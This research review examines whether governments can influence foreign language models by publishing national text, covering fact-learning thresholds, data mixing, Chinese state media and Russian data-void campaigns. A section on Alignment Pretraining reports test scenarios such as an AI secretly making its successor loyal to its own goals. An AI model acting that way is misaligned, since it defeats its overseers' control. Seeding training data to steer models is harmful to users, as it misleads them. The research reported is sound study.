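The first models had 70 million parameters and were trained on text that included 320,000 biographies. When biographies made up 10% to 25% of the training text, the models got less than 1% of the facts right. At 30% they got 7% right, at 35% they got 28%, and at 45% they got 58%. Models with 410 million parameters, trained with four times as many biographies, got almost none right when biographies made up 30% or less of the text, and about 80% right when they made up 40%.

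Longer training barely helped below the threshold. Gu and colleagues kept the ratio at 20% and trained the smaller model 16 times as long, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, but it still learned almost none of them.

Larger models had lower thresholds. At a fixed ratio, small models learned almost nothing, but above a certain size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%. A large model might therefore learn a lot from a corpus that had no effect on a small one.

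These mixing ratios are thousands of times higher than any country could expect for its national corpus. But according to Gu and colleagues, the threshold depends on how often each individual fact appears, so a government should compare that frequency instead of the ratio.

### Why a model leaves rare facts out

A model can store only so much information in its fixed number of parameters. Training reduces the average error of the model's predictions, so the model stores whatever reduces that average most. Gu and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack with the items that are worth most for the space they take up.

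Suppose that one unit of storage used for a fact about Gracie Howell reduces the average error by one millionth, because the fact seldom comes up. The same unit used for a pattern in ordinary web text, such as a turn of phrase, reduces it by two millionths. A well-trained model stores the pattern. If the fact came up three times as often, storing it would reduce the error more than storing the pattern would. Since every biography appears equally often, nearly all of them become worth storing at about the same point, which produces the sudden jump.

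In symbols, let *r* be the share of biographies in the training text and *p* the frequency of one fact within the biographies. Let *v(M)* be the reduction in error on web text from one more unit of storage in a model of capacity *M*. The facts become worth storing when

*r* × *p* > (1 − *r*) × *v(M)*

Longer training does not help, because it changes neither side of the comparison. A larger model has already stored the most useful web patterns, which lowers *v(M)* and makes rarer facts worth learning. If the error on web text falls with model size as a power law, as it usually does, the threshold frequency for a fact is proportional to 1/*M*^(α+1), where α describes how fast that error falls. Gu and colleagues predicted an exponent of 1.28 from their web-text results and measured 1.15 on the biographies. With the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

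They found a similar pattern in existing models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families. They used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often the web mentions a fact. Within each family, larger models could generally recall facts that were less popular.

A national corpus would probably not have a single sharp threshold. The biographies all have the same form, while laws, newspapers and schoolbooks contain many kinds of facts, each with its own frequency. The theory also assumes that the facts have nothing in common with the rest of the training text. Estonian tenancy law has much in common with other countries' tenancy law, which should make it easier to learn but also easier to confuse with theirs. The largest model that Gu and colleagues trained had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models.

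Text that appears too rarely to teach a model individual facts can still improve its command of a language. The team behind AMALIA, Portugal's national model, took an existing European model and trained it further on an early version of the Arquivo.pt corpus. Vinagre and colleagues found that this made the model markedly better at predicting the next token in that corpus. They then gave the models from before and after this training the first half of 1,000 documents and asked them to complete the rest. On average, each model reproduced only 0.7 words before diverging from the document. With a ruling or a statute, the same result would mean that a model writes fluent legal Portuguese but doesn't reproduce the exact wording, which resembles the mistakes that models made on Colombian and Islamic law.

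### Two ways to get facts over the threshold

If frequency decides what a model learns, one remedy is to show it fewer facts more often. In an experiment by Gu and colleagues, a model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies. When they kept a random quarter of the biographies and repeated those more often, the model got 24% of all the facts right, nearly everything it was shown. Keeping 56% raised the score to 40%. Keeping 62.5% made each biography too rare again, and the score fell back to almost zero.

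The other remedy is to restate facts in fewer words, so that each appears more often in the same amount of text. The researchers took real Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people and wrote a short line for each with the person's name, birth date and occupation. They added these lines to the full biographies and kept the overall mixing ratio at 10%. When the lines had a tenth as many tokens as the biographies, the model learned about four times as many facts. When they had three-tenths as many, it learned about 20 times as many.

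A government can use only the second remedy, adding short restatements, by itself. Discarding part of a corpus helps if the developer gives the remainder the same share of the training text as before, but many developers sample sources in proportion to their size, so a smaller corpus gets a smaller share. Restatements make each fact appear more often whichever way the developer samples. The Estonian court could publish its full ruling with a one-sentence summary, and the ministry could state the same rule in a table of notice periods and in a list of questions and answers. The wording should vary, because filters may remove near-identical copies.

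### One token in 33,000

Consider a government that publishes 1.1 billion tokens of clean text. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives a training total of about 36 trillion tokens, in 119 languages and dialects. If the developer included the whole corpus once, its share would be

1.1 billion ÷ 36 trillion ≈ 0.003%, or about one token in 33,000.

The newer *DeepSeek-V4* reports 33 trillion tokens for its largest model, which gives one in 30,000.

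The corpus's share of the text in its own language can be very different. The table below uses the word counts in *FineWeb2* as a stand-in for the text that developers already have. It assumes two tokens per word, which makes the new corpus 550 million words, though the true ratio varies between languages.

| Language | Words in FineWeb2 | New corpus as a share of the combined text |
|---|---|---|
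| Mandarin Chinese | 543.5 billion | 0.1% |
| Portuguese | 109.5 billion | 0.5% |
| Estonian | 6.6 billion | 8% |
| Icelandic | 1.7 billion | 24% |
| Basque | 0.7 billion | 44% |
| Welsh | 0.5 billion | 51% |

A government's share of the text on a single subject can be even larger. If the web has two million words on Estonian tenancy law and the government publishes three million more, it has supplied 60% of the text on that subject.

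How often a fact appears in the whole training text influences whether the model stores it at all, so even a fact that makes up a large share of Estonian text must meet the threshold. The share of text on a subject that gives each version of a fact influences which version the model learns. Training pushes a model to give each continuation a probability that matches how often it followed similar text. If nine in ten Estonian passages about ending a lease give the current notice period and one gives the old one, the model should strongly favour the current period. Unrelated text, such as billions of English words about football, makes little difference to that prediction.

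This is why the share within the subject can matter more, especially when existing sources are few, outdated or wrong. It also suggests that Portugal would find it hard to change which jurisdiction a model assumes by default. Portugal could supply most of what the model reads about the Portuguese labour code, but a question in Portuguese about dismissal that names no country resembles all the Portuguese-language text on dismissal, most of which is Brazilian.

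The biography experiments also allow a very rough estimate of how often a fact must appear in a frontier model's training data before the model learns it. The model with 70 million parameters began to learn biographies when each one appeared about once in 100 million tokens. Extending the measured relationship to the largest Qwen3 model, which has 235 billion parameters, suggests a threshold of about 30 appearances in 36 trillion tokens. Qwen3 uses only 22 billion of its parameters for any one token, and if only those count, the threshold is nearer 500. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the range that Gu and colleagues tested, so they indicate an order of magnitude at best. Still, a rule that appears only in one statute and three rulings would probably fall short, while a rule that also appears in newspapers, textbooks and official guidance might reach the threshold.

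### How the developer's weights change the result

All these figures assume that the model sees the corpus once. If a developer repeats it ten times, its share rises to one token in 3,300. The developer can also leave it out. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods developers use to decide how much weight to give each source. A common default is to sample sources in proportion to their size. Developers also give extra weight to scarce sources and to those they consider good, such as Wikipedia.

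Multilingual models often use a formula called temperature sampling to favour small sources. It raises each source's original share to the power 1/*T* and then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. A *T* of 1 leaves the shares unchanged, and higher values make them more equal. In a simplified mixture with only two sources, the new corpus and everything else, the formula has a large effect:

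| Temperature *T* | Share of the new corpus | Times the model would see it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 1 |
| 1.43 (used for mBERT) | 0.07% | 23 |
| 3.33 (used for mT5) | 4% | about 1,400 |

A developer is unlikely to repeat any text 1,400 times, because a model can overfit to text it sees too often. Chen and colleagues describe a method called UniMax that caps the number of repeats for this reason.

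The stage of training at which a corpus is added also matters. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a South Korean model, lists a final stage of about 140 billion tokens. If the developer added the government's corpus there, it would make up nearly 1% of that stage's text. But later stages usually concentrate on other material. The planned share of English in A.X K2's training rose from 73% in the first stage to 90% in the last, and Qwen3's second stage increased the proportion of science, code and reasoning.

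Developers may also underestimate what a small corpus can do. Qwen3's team labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by field, educational value and other qualities, then chose its mixture by training small test models. Gu and colleagues warn that such tests can mislead. If a test model is below the size needed to learn Estonian law from the mixture, adding the corpus will appear to have no effect, even though the full-sized model might have learned from it.

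### Do developers already have more text than the state can offer?

A government's corpus may be superfluous if developers have already collected more text in the language than the state owns. They clearly have for Mandarin, and probably have for Estonian. FineWeb2 contains 6.6 billion words of Estonian, more than the 4 billion that Estonia offered Meta, and a developer's private collection may be larger. Some of the state's text will also be on the web already, so the corpus would add less new text than its size suggests.

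The objection is weaker for languages with less text on the web. *PashtoCorp* (2026) assembled 1.25 billion words of Pashto, spoken mainly in Afghanistan and Pakistan. FineWeb2 has 337 million words of Southern Pashto, and CC-100, an older dataset, has about 54 million words of Pashto. These figures somewhat overstate the new corpus's advantage, because its quality filter removed only documents of fewer than ten words and its language check looked for a range of characters that Arabic and Persian also use. But even if half the corpus were unusable, the rest would still be almost twice the size of FineWeb2's Southern Pashto collection.

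Portugal's archive also shows that a state can hold a lot of text that model builders have not used. An earlier project, GlórIA, took only news sites from Arquivo.pt and obtained 0.8 billion tokens, while Vinagre and colleagues extracted 41 billion. Some of the archive's pages will also be in Common Crawl, but Arquivo.pt has saved pages since 1996, and the Common Crawl snapshots in FineWeb2 begin in 2013.

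The amount of text in a language also doesn't show which kinds of text are missing. In FineWeb2, 70% of the 1,868 combinations of language and script get more than half their documents from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Even in the far larger Portuguese corpus, news and blogs account for 85% of the tokens. A developer could have billions of words in a language and still lack most of its court rulings. A few million words of tenancy decisions could help the tenant in Tallinn more than another billion words of news.

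A government can test the objection before paying for a corpus. FineWeb2 is free to download, so officials can check how many of their statutes, rulings and schoolbooks it already contains. Penedo and colleagues also released the version from before quality filtering. If a ruling appears there but not in the final dataset, the filters removed it, and the court may only need to publish it in a cleaner format. If it appears in neither, a crawler may never have reached it, or an earlier step may have discarded it.

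## Has text published by states already changed what foreign models say?

The best evidence that a state's text has changed foreign models comes from China. The Communist Party's Publicity Department scripts articles that newspapers print as ordinary news, written for newspaper readers and not for AI developers. Copies have spread across the open web, where foreign developers collect training data. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports six studies that followed this text from the web into models' answers.

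### Chinese state text in the training data

The team started with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, then added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine. They call all this "state-coordinated media" and avoid the word "propaganda" because people also use it to attack media they dislike.

They then searched for copies in CulturaX, an open dataset built from Common Crawl. A page counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles that a reader would generally suspect copying. They found 3.1 million matches, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language pages. The rate was about the same for pages mentioning football or the weather, but for pages mentioning political leaders and institutions it ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

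Pages matching state text outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance because it counts state text on every site where it appears, but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers looked for copies of both, using collections of similar size, they found 12 times as many matches for state text.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not release their training data, so the team tested whether their models had memorised state-coordinated media. It picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of that media, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced nearly the same ending. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a share at least as high as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. The state phrases were no easier to guess, since only 6% of their openings had a single continuation in a sample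 of web pages, compared with 44% for the other phrases. The models had therefore probably seen the state text in training. Messing (2026), one of the team, repeated the test on newer models, which completed substantially more of the phrases.

### What more state text did to a small model

A model can memorise a text without changing its answers on anything else. To look for such a change, the team continued pretraining three copies of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model that had seen very little Chinese. One copy got scripted news, another got unscripted articles on similar topics from state-controlled newspapers, and the third got ordinary Chinese web pages. All three then got the same English fine-tuning. For each of 144 questions about China, GPT-4o compared each copy's answer with that of a model trained without the extra Chinese text, and chose the one more favourable to China.

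After 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer in almost 80% of comparisons, rather than the roughly half expected if the extra text had made no difference. Each example had at most 512 tokens, so the model saw no more than 3.3 million tokens of scripted news, or 0.3% of the 1.1-billion-token national corpus imagined in the previous section. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model replied that it was. After 64,000 examples, the model replied that "China is a democratic country".

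Ordinary Chinese web pages also made the answers more favourable, though less than scripted news did. So some of the effect comes from Chinese text in general, which censorship has also shaped. The change was greatest for questions in Chinese, and it spread most to languages that share many tokens with Chinese. Answers about other countries changed much less. Results were similar with the newer Llama 3.1 8B.

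One of Nature's referees objected that commercial models are trained on state text mixed with neutral and critical material, whereas this small model was trained on almost nothing else. The state text also came late in its training, when text tends to have more influence. Waight and colleagues agree that they cannot tell how closely the experiment resembles commercial training. The experiment shows that state text can shift a model's answers, but not how far it has shifted ChatGPT's. The effect was smaller when the later fine-tuning was in Chinese.

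### The same question in two languages

If Chinese state text has influenced commercial models, they should describe China more favourably in Chinese than in English. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 70 questions about China in both languages and translated the answers, so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which language each answer came from. The assistants judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions on other subjects the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

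When AI models were the judges, the Chinese prompt won between 69% of comparisons (for Claude Sonnet) and 88% (for Claude Opus). The pattern also held for questions that real people typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

The last study compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their language's speakers, including Estonia, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. The researchers asked models roughly 134 questions about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in the national language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language favoured it. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, by the same researchers, reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5. Messing found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in current models.

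For countries with the freest press, a group that includes Estonia and Lithuania, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or somewhat less so. A small democracy should therefore not expect text in its language to produce flattering answers, because its newspapers criticise the government and models learn from that criticism too.

### Why no single study is decisive

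Each of the six results has another possible explanation. CulturaX may differ from the data that OpenAI and Anthropic used. Memorised phrases show that a model was trained on a text, but not that the text changed the opinions in its answers. The gap between Chinese and English answers could come from the attitudes of ordinary Chinese writers, or from differences in how developers fine-tune each language. Countries without a free press differ from others in many ways that might affect what people write online.

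Waight and colleagues argue that state control of the media is the best explanation for all six results taken together. Much of the support comes from the pretraining experiment, in which scripted articles shifted the model more than other Chinese news on similar topics. National pride could make Chinese text more favourable to China, but it would not easily explain that difference. None of the studies measures how much of the gap in commercial models comes from the state, and the team found no evidence that any government had deliberately tried to influence the models.

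### Which small jurisdictions could have the same influence?

Waight and colleagues hypothesize that an institution has the most influence when it produces a critical mass of a particular kind of text, phrases its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is underrepresented in training data and spoken mostly in one country. They did not test each condition separately.

Iceland and Estonia meet the language condition. They probably also meet the other conditions in law and public administration, where the state writes much of the available text and its statutes, forms and guidance repeat the same terms. They don't meet them in politics, because journalists, parties and private citizens write a great deal about the government and disagree with one another. A government could make that text consistent only by controlling the press.

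Portugal, Austria and New Zealand do not meet the language condition. The 37-country study counted Portuguese as Brazil's language. Wales meets the condition only in Welsh. The Navajo Nation has its own language but probably too little text to reach a critical mass. A modest amount of bad text could therefore dominate, as it did on the Greenlandic Wikipedia.

Taiwan is in the hardest position, because it shares a language with a state that meets the conditions much better. When the team in the pretraining experiment trained Llama on scripted news in simplified characters, the effect among the other languages and scripts tested was largest for questions in traditional characters, which Taiwan uses. Taiwanese text would have to compete with mainland text on the same subjects, including Taiwan itself.

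### A harmless case: vaccination schedules

China's scripted news is a poor guide to what happens when a government publishes useful facts. For a closer comparison, reported in their supplement, Waight and colleagues collected the official childhood vaccination schedules of 59 countries, with 1,128 recommended doses in total. They then asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus how many months old a child should be for each dose, using each country's main language but not naming the country.

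The models gave the age recommended in the United States more often than any other. Many countries recommend the same age, but even when only doses with a different recommended age were counted, the models gave the American age for 51% (Claude Opus) to 69% (GPT-4) of them.

Countries did better if they had a language largely to themselves. The team estimated that GPT-4o would give the national age 8% of the time for a country with 60% of its language's speakers, and 17% for one with 98%. In some answers, the models mentioned the country's health ministry without being asked. These results support the idea that official information can reach a model, and that an exclusive language helps.

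But 17% is low for a text that seems to suit the conditions so well, since health ministries are almost the only official source for their schedules and publish them in a standard form. The test was strict, because it required the exact month, and the models are now old. The questions also named no country, so a wrong answer could mean either that the model didn't know a country's schedule or that it defaulted to the American one.

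### The dispute over the Pravda network

In Russia's case, the influence was probably deliberate. The Pravda network, run from Moscow, republishes pro-Kremlin claims on about 150 websites. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to an American Sunlight Project figure cited in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, identified them as disinformation in 48.2%, and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%.

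A month later, researchers in Manchester and Bern reported a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025). They gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts, repeating each several times. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four of those 34 used the site to support the claim. All 34 answered narrow prompts about details that mainstream media had not covered. The researchers attribute these citations to data voids, which are subjects with so little reliable text that whatever is available dominates the answer. They argue that if the network had influenced models more generally, its sites should also have appeared in answers about better-known claims.

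Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and for not publishing them all. But the prompts cannot explain the whole difference between the two studies' results. Five of the 13 prompts in Alyukov and colleagues' study came from NewsGuard's report, and these produced 160 answers. Even if all 21 of the study's false answers had come from those five prompts, the rate for them would have been only 13%. The two teams also tested different sets of chatbots and may have judged the answers differently.

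Influence through a data void can still be deliberate, since someone can fill the void on purpose. In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025) of NewsGuard describes a false Russian story that a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen had died in a strike on Ukraine. Several chatbots repeated the story. There was little else for them to find, because the name had previously been linked only to an obscure 19th-century emigrant.

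Small languages are more exposed to this problem. Sadeghi points to tests by The Times and a Nordic research group, in which chatbots were particularly likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. A national corpus would have influence because there is so little other text in the language, but that shortage also gives influence to anyone else who publishes in it.

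Later audits have not settled the dispute. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) reports that the think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About one in six supported or amplified the claims, and 52% refuted them. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics chosen because mainstream media had barely covered them, and found far higher rates.

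| Audit | Date | Subject of the questions | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | April 2025 | A mix of well-known and obscure Kremlin claims | 5% |
| Demos | July 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned organisation | About 17% |
| GDI | October 2026 | Contested topics with little mainstream coverage | 70–71% |

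*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) reports a larger, automated audit in which leading chatbots repeated and cited Kremlin propaganda much less than previous work suggested, especially in answer to general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they challenged it more than half the time. The paper blames the earlier alarm on audits that used too few questions. Its results are consistent with GDI's high figure if most people ask about well-covered events, because GDI deliberately looked for gaps in coverage.

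### Training and retrieval

The audits of Russian content are mostly evidence about retrieval. A developer can block a Pravda site from a chatbot's search results without retraining the model. But when NewsGuard repeated its audit in May 2025, it found that some chatbots that no longer cited Pravda sites still repeated the same stories from other unreliable pages.

There is less evidence that the network has influenced models through training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found that the Common Crawl archive held about 40,000 English-language pages from the network by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. A single monthly release contains roughly two billion pages, so the network's pages are a tiny share overall, though they could be a large share of the text on an obscure subject.

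DFRLab could not test whether Llama 3.1 405B had learned from these pages, because most of them were published after the model's training data ends in December 2023. It tested older material instead. An article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, containing a false claim about biological laboratories in Ukraine, appeared in Common Crawl at least 17 times in 2023. When DFRLab gave the model the article's opening sentence, the model continued the article almost word for word. But DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from that operation's website.

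A crawler can also save a page without saving its text. DFRLab found this on a network of pro-Chinese sites that load their articles through JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler does not run. A court database that loads its rulings this way would have the same problem.

DFRLab's results are too mixed to justify its prediction that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly skew" future models on Russian foreign policy. The Chinese case remains the stronger evidence for influence through training, where the state text is far more plentiful and has had many years to spread.

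It is also easier for users to check who published a claim when a chatbot retrieves it from a page it can link to. A model that learned the same claim in training usually states it without a source. Waight and colleagues compare this to laundering, because a government's message then looks like neutral information.

### What separates a fair account from propaganda?

Estonia openly says it wants to change foreign models. China's scripted articles influenced models too, though as far as anyone knows, nobody wrote them for that purpose. Intending to influence a model therefore does not make a text propaganda. Better tests are whether the text is attributed, draws on a range of sources and is accurate.

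Attribution means that readers can tell who is making a claim. GDI accepts that a chatbot may cite even a hostile state's website if it names the source clearly and puts the claim in context. Scripted articles fail this test because they appear in newspapers as ordinary reporting. A ministry's page passes, but the ministry's name may get lost in training. This matters little for a notice period, which is set by law, but more if a model repeats as fact the ministry's claim that its housing policy has worked.

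A government also needs to allow views other than its own. Chinese state text is influential partly because censorship removes the criticism that would otherwise appear beside it. A democratic state can publish material that includes disagreement, such as full parliamentary debates and court rulings against the government. If it released only ministers' speeches, its corpus would be one-sided even if every speech were accurate and signed.

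Accuracy still has to matter more than balance, because it doesn't help Denmark if a chatbot treats the death of an invented pilot as disputed. Alyukov and colleagues found 30 answers in which a Pravda citation did not support the false claim, and about a third of these presented the site as one of several "conflicting reports".

A statute, a vaccination schedule or a dictionary easily passes these tests. The tests are less useful for a state's account of its own history or of its treatment of a minority, which can be accurate and signed but leave a lot out. Estonia could reduce that risk by including what its Russian-speaking residents have written about the same events.

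### Would defences against propaganda also block official text?

Blocking particular websites would do legitimate publishers little harm. GDI suggests a regularly updated list of sites tied to malicious state actors, and DFRLab recommends filtering harmful material out of public archives before training. A ministry that publishes under its own name would be blocked only if a developer excluded every government site.

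But such lists also miss a lot of state text. Only 12% of the pages that matched Chinese state text were on a known government or news site, and the Pravda network keeps adding new addresses. Official bans have not kept state media out of chatbots either. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders found most chatbots give users access to content from Russian outlets under EU sanctions.

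Developers could instead look for coordinated wording, wherever it appears. This would catch more propaganda but also official text, because a count of shared five-word sequences cannot distinguish a party slogan from a section of a tenancy act quoted on hundreds of websites. A limit on the share of a language's text that any one institution may supply would have a similar drawback. It would hardly affect Mandarin, but a single government corpus in Welsh or Basque could easily exceed it.

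Another defence would be to make answers the same in every language. Waight and colleagues note that companies could do this by translating questions internally or through extensive fine-tuning, though they think it would hide the influence of institutions without removing it. It might reduce the pro-government bias of answers in Turkmen, for example. But Estonians could also lose the local knowledge that models draw from Estonian text, and the vaccination results suggest that American answers would often replace it.

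Filling data voids doesn't have this drawback. Alyukov and colleagues recommend more support for journalism and academic research, and want search engines to work with reputable news organisations on subjects that lack good coverage. Governments can help too. The Danish Defence Command told NewsGuard by email that the story about the pilot was false. If it also published the denial online, in Danish and English, chatbots would have a reliable source to cite.

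## Do values learned from documents survive the developer's later training?

A model is trained on a government's published text before post-training turns it into an assistant. If post-training replaces the values the model learned from documents, publishing more text will not help. Some researchers have tracked a model's opinions through post-training. Others have trained models on documents that promote a value and measured how much of that value remained after post-training.

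### Where an assistant gets its opinions

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the opinions of four small open-weight models during post-training. They chose 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. The questions call for a judgement, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", rather than a fact, such as the current immigration rate. At regular intervals, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

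The researchers averaged the probabilities for each topic and compared the averages at the start and end of a training stage. They call the difference drift. If the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose from 0.2 to 0.5, the drift would be 0.3.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' opinions early and often substantially. WildChat is a public dataset of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5. Training a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on it raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38 within the first 9% of training. Alpaca is a public dataset of tasks and answers generated by a model. Training the same Llama model on it barely increased the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive answer by 0.15.

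These changes matched the examples. Among the examples resembling the test questions, 72% of WildChat's answers were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Supervised fine-tuning makes the example answers more probable, so a model trained on many neutral answers learns to give them. Yet both datasets are mainly meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to express a view on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues also cite a 2026 blog post that found the same pattern in Google's Gemini, whose safety behaviour came mostly from supervised fine-tuning.

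Preference optimisation usually changed the models' values much less. The researchers trained the fine-tuned models on two popular sets of answer pairs, using three common methods (PPO, DPO and SimPO). On the three topics in their table, drift was mostly below 0.2, although SimPO raised support on climate change by 0.27. Drift was usually small because the preferred and rejected answers tended to differ in length, tone or style, but seldom in the position they took. If both answers about abortion are neutral, for example, marking the better-written one as preferred doesn't train the model to take a side.

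To test answer pairs with stronger contrasts, the team had another model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one in favour and one against. When the pairs favoured support for immigration, DPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15. PPO had almost no effect, because it penalises a model for moving away from its fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned model seldom opposed immigration, and when the pairs favoured opposition, DPO moved it only part of the way towards opposition.

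A developer can therefore change a model's opinions at either stage, and may do so by accident. But the study began after pretraining, so it does not show how much documents contributed to the models' initial opinions.

### Documents whose effect lasted

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained on text about treacherous AI systems learns to predict treachery from an AI assistant, and then behaves that way itself. They pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI.

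The researchers trained one version on ordinary web text and another on web text with most material about AI removed. They trained the remaining two on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

The test had 4,174 questions with two options each. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the official goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers call the second option misaligned. They wrote documents about situations like those in 2,671 of the questions and kept the other 1,503 to see whether the effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

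| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices on questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

All four versions then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. A large difference remained afterwards. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model first trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model first trained on ordinary web text.

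The effect of the documents about bad behaviour did not last in the same way. After post-training, the model trained on them made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a behaviour may be easier to train out of a model if it appeared often in the model's earlier training data. This result is a reason not to assume that documents will always push a model's final answers towards the behaviour they describe.

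Adding the documents late worked almost as well as including them throughout pretraining. The team took a finished base model and trained it on another billion tokens, half of them from the documents about good behaviour. After post-training, this model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout, which had about ten times as many of them. A developer could therefore try this on an existing model without repeating its pretraining.

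The quantities are less encouraging for a government. One per cent of the 36 trillion tokens in Qwen3's training would be 360 billion, more than 300 times the hypothetical national corpus of 1.1 billion tokens described earlier. The late version needed only 500 million tokens, which a government could supply, but they made up half the text in the final stage, and only the developer can set that share. Nobody knows whether a larger model needs the same share of such text or only the same number of tokens.

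Documents can also influence what a model learns from later training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended values they were trained on beforehand. Fine-tuning examples show what an assistant does but often not why, and the documents can supply the reason.

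### An advantage that vanished after 5,000 examples

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested a value that developers' training mostly ignores. They work for Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for animals. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on about 3,000 synthetic reports and policy papers that presented concern for animal welfare as part of competent decision-making. For comparison, they trained another copy on a similar number of questions about animals with compassionate answers.

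A 26-question test measured how far each model took animals' interests into account, for instance in farming or city planning. The copy trained on documents scored 76.8% and the copy trained on questions and answers scored 40.4%. Brazilek and Tidmarsh then trained both copies on ordinary instruction examples unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

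The first comparison was uneven, because the documents contained 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the answers only 0.19 million. Part of the gap closed because the other copy improved, so the final tie does not mean that the documents' effect fell to zero. But most of the loss is clear from the document-trained copy's own score, which fell by 29 points within the first 2,500 examples.

In another of the paper's experiments, models trained on documents about animals also showed more compassion towards humans than models trained on documents about urban density. This difference survived instruction tuning.

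The paper also found that documents describing AI assistants as naturally compassionate towards animals had more effect than documents that discussed animal welfare without mentioning AI. National corpora consist almost entirely of text that doesn't mention AI. An Estonian newspaper, for example, may contain a lot about how people should treat their parents but very little about how an AI assistant should advise people on the subject.

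### 164 examples against 190 million tokens

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built a fictional world so that the models' existing knowledge would not interfere. In it, AI clerks assign trading voyages to ships' crews. Some documents described clerks who follow a Charter, which gives each voyage to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year and has further rules for ties. Others described clerks who maximise profit by always choosing the cheapest crew.

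The main model was GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with about 110 billion parameters. One copy was trained on Charter documents, another on profit documents and a third on neither. All three then received general instruction tuning and training on 8,192 examples of clerks at work. In these examples, the Charter's choice was also the cheapest crew, so the models could learn the task but not whether the clerks were following the Charter or seeking profit. The researchers then tested the models on cases where the Charter's choice differed from the most profitable one.

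The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning after replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that contradicted the documents. The remaining percentages in the table cover choices of other crews and unreadable answers.

| Documents | Fine-tuning examples | Chose the Charter's crew | Chose the cheapest crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% | 7% |
| Neither | All ambiguous | 37% | 55% |
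| Charter | 2% favour profit | 13% | 82% |
| Neither | 2% favour profit | 5% | 92% |
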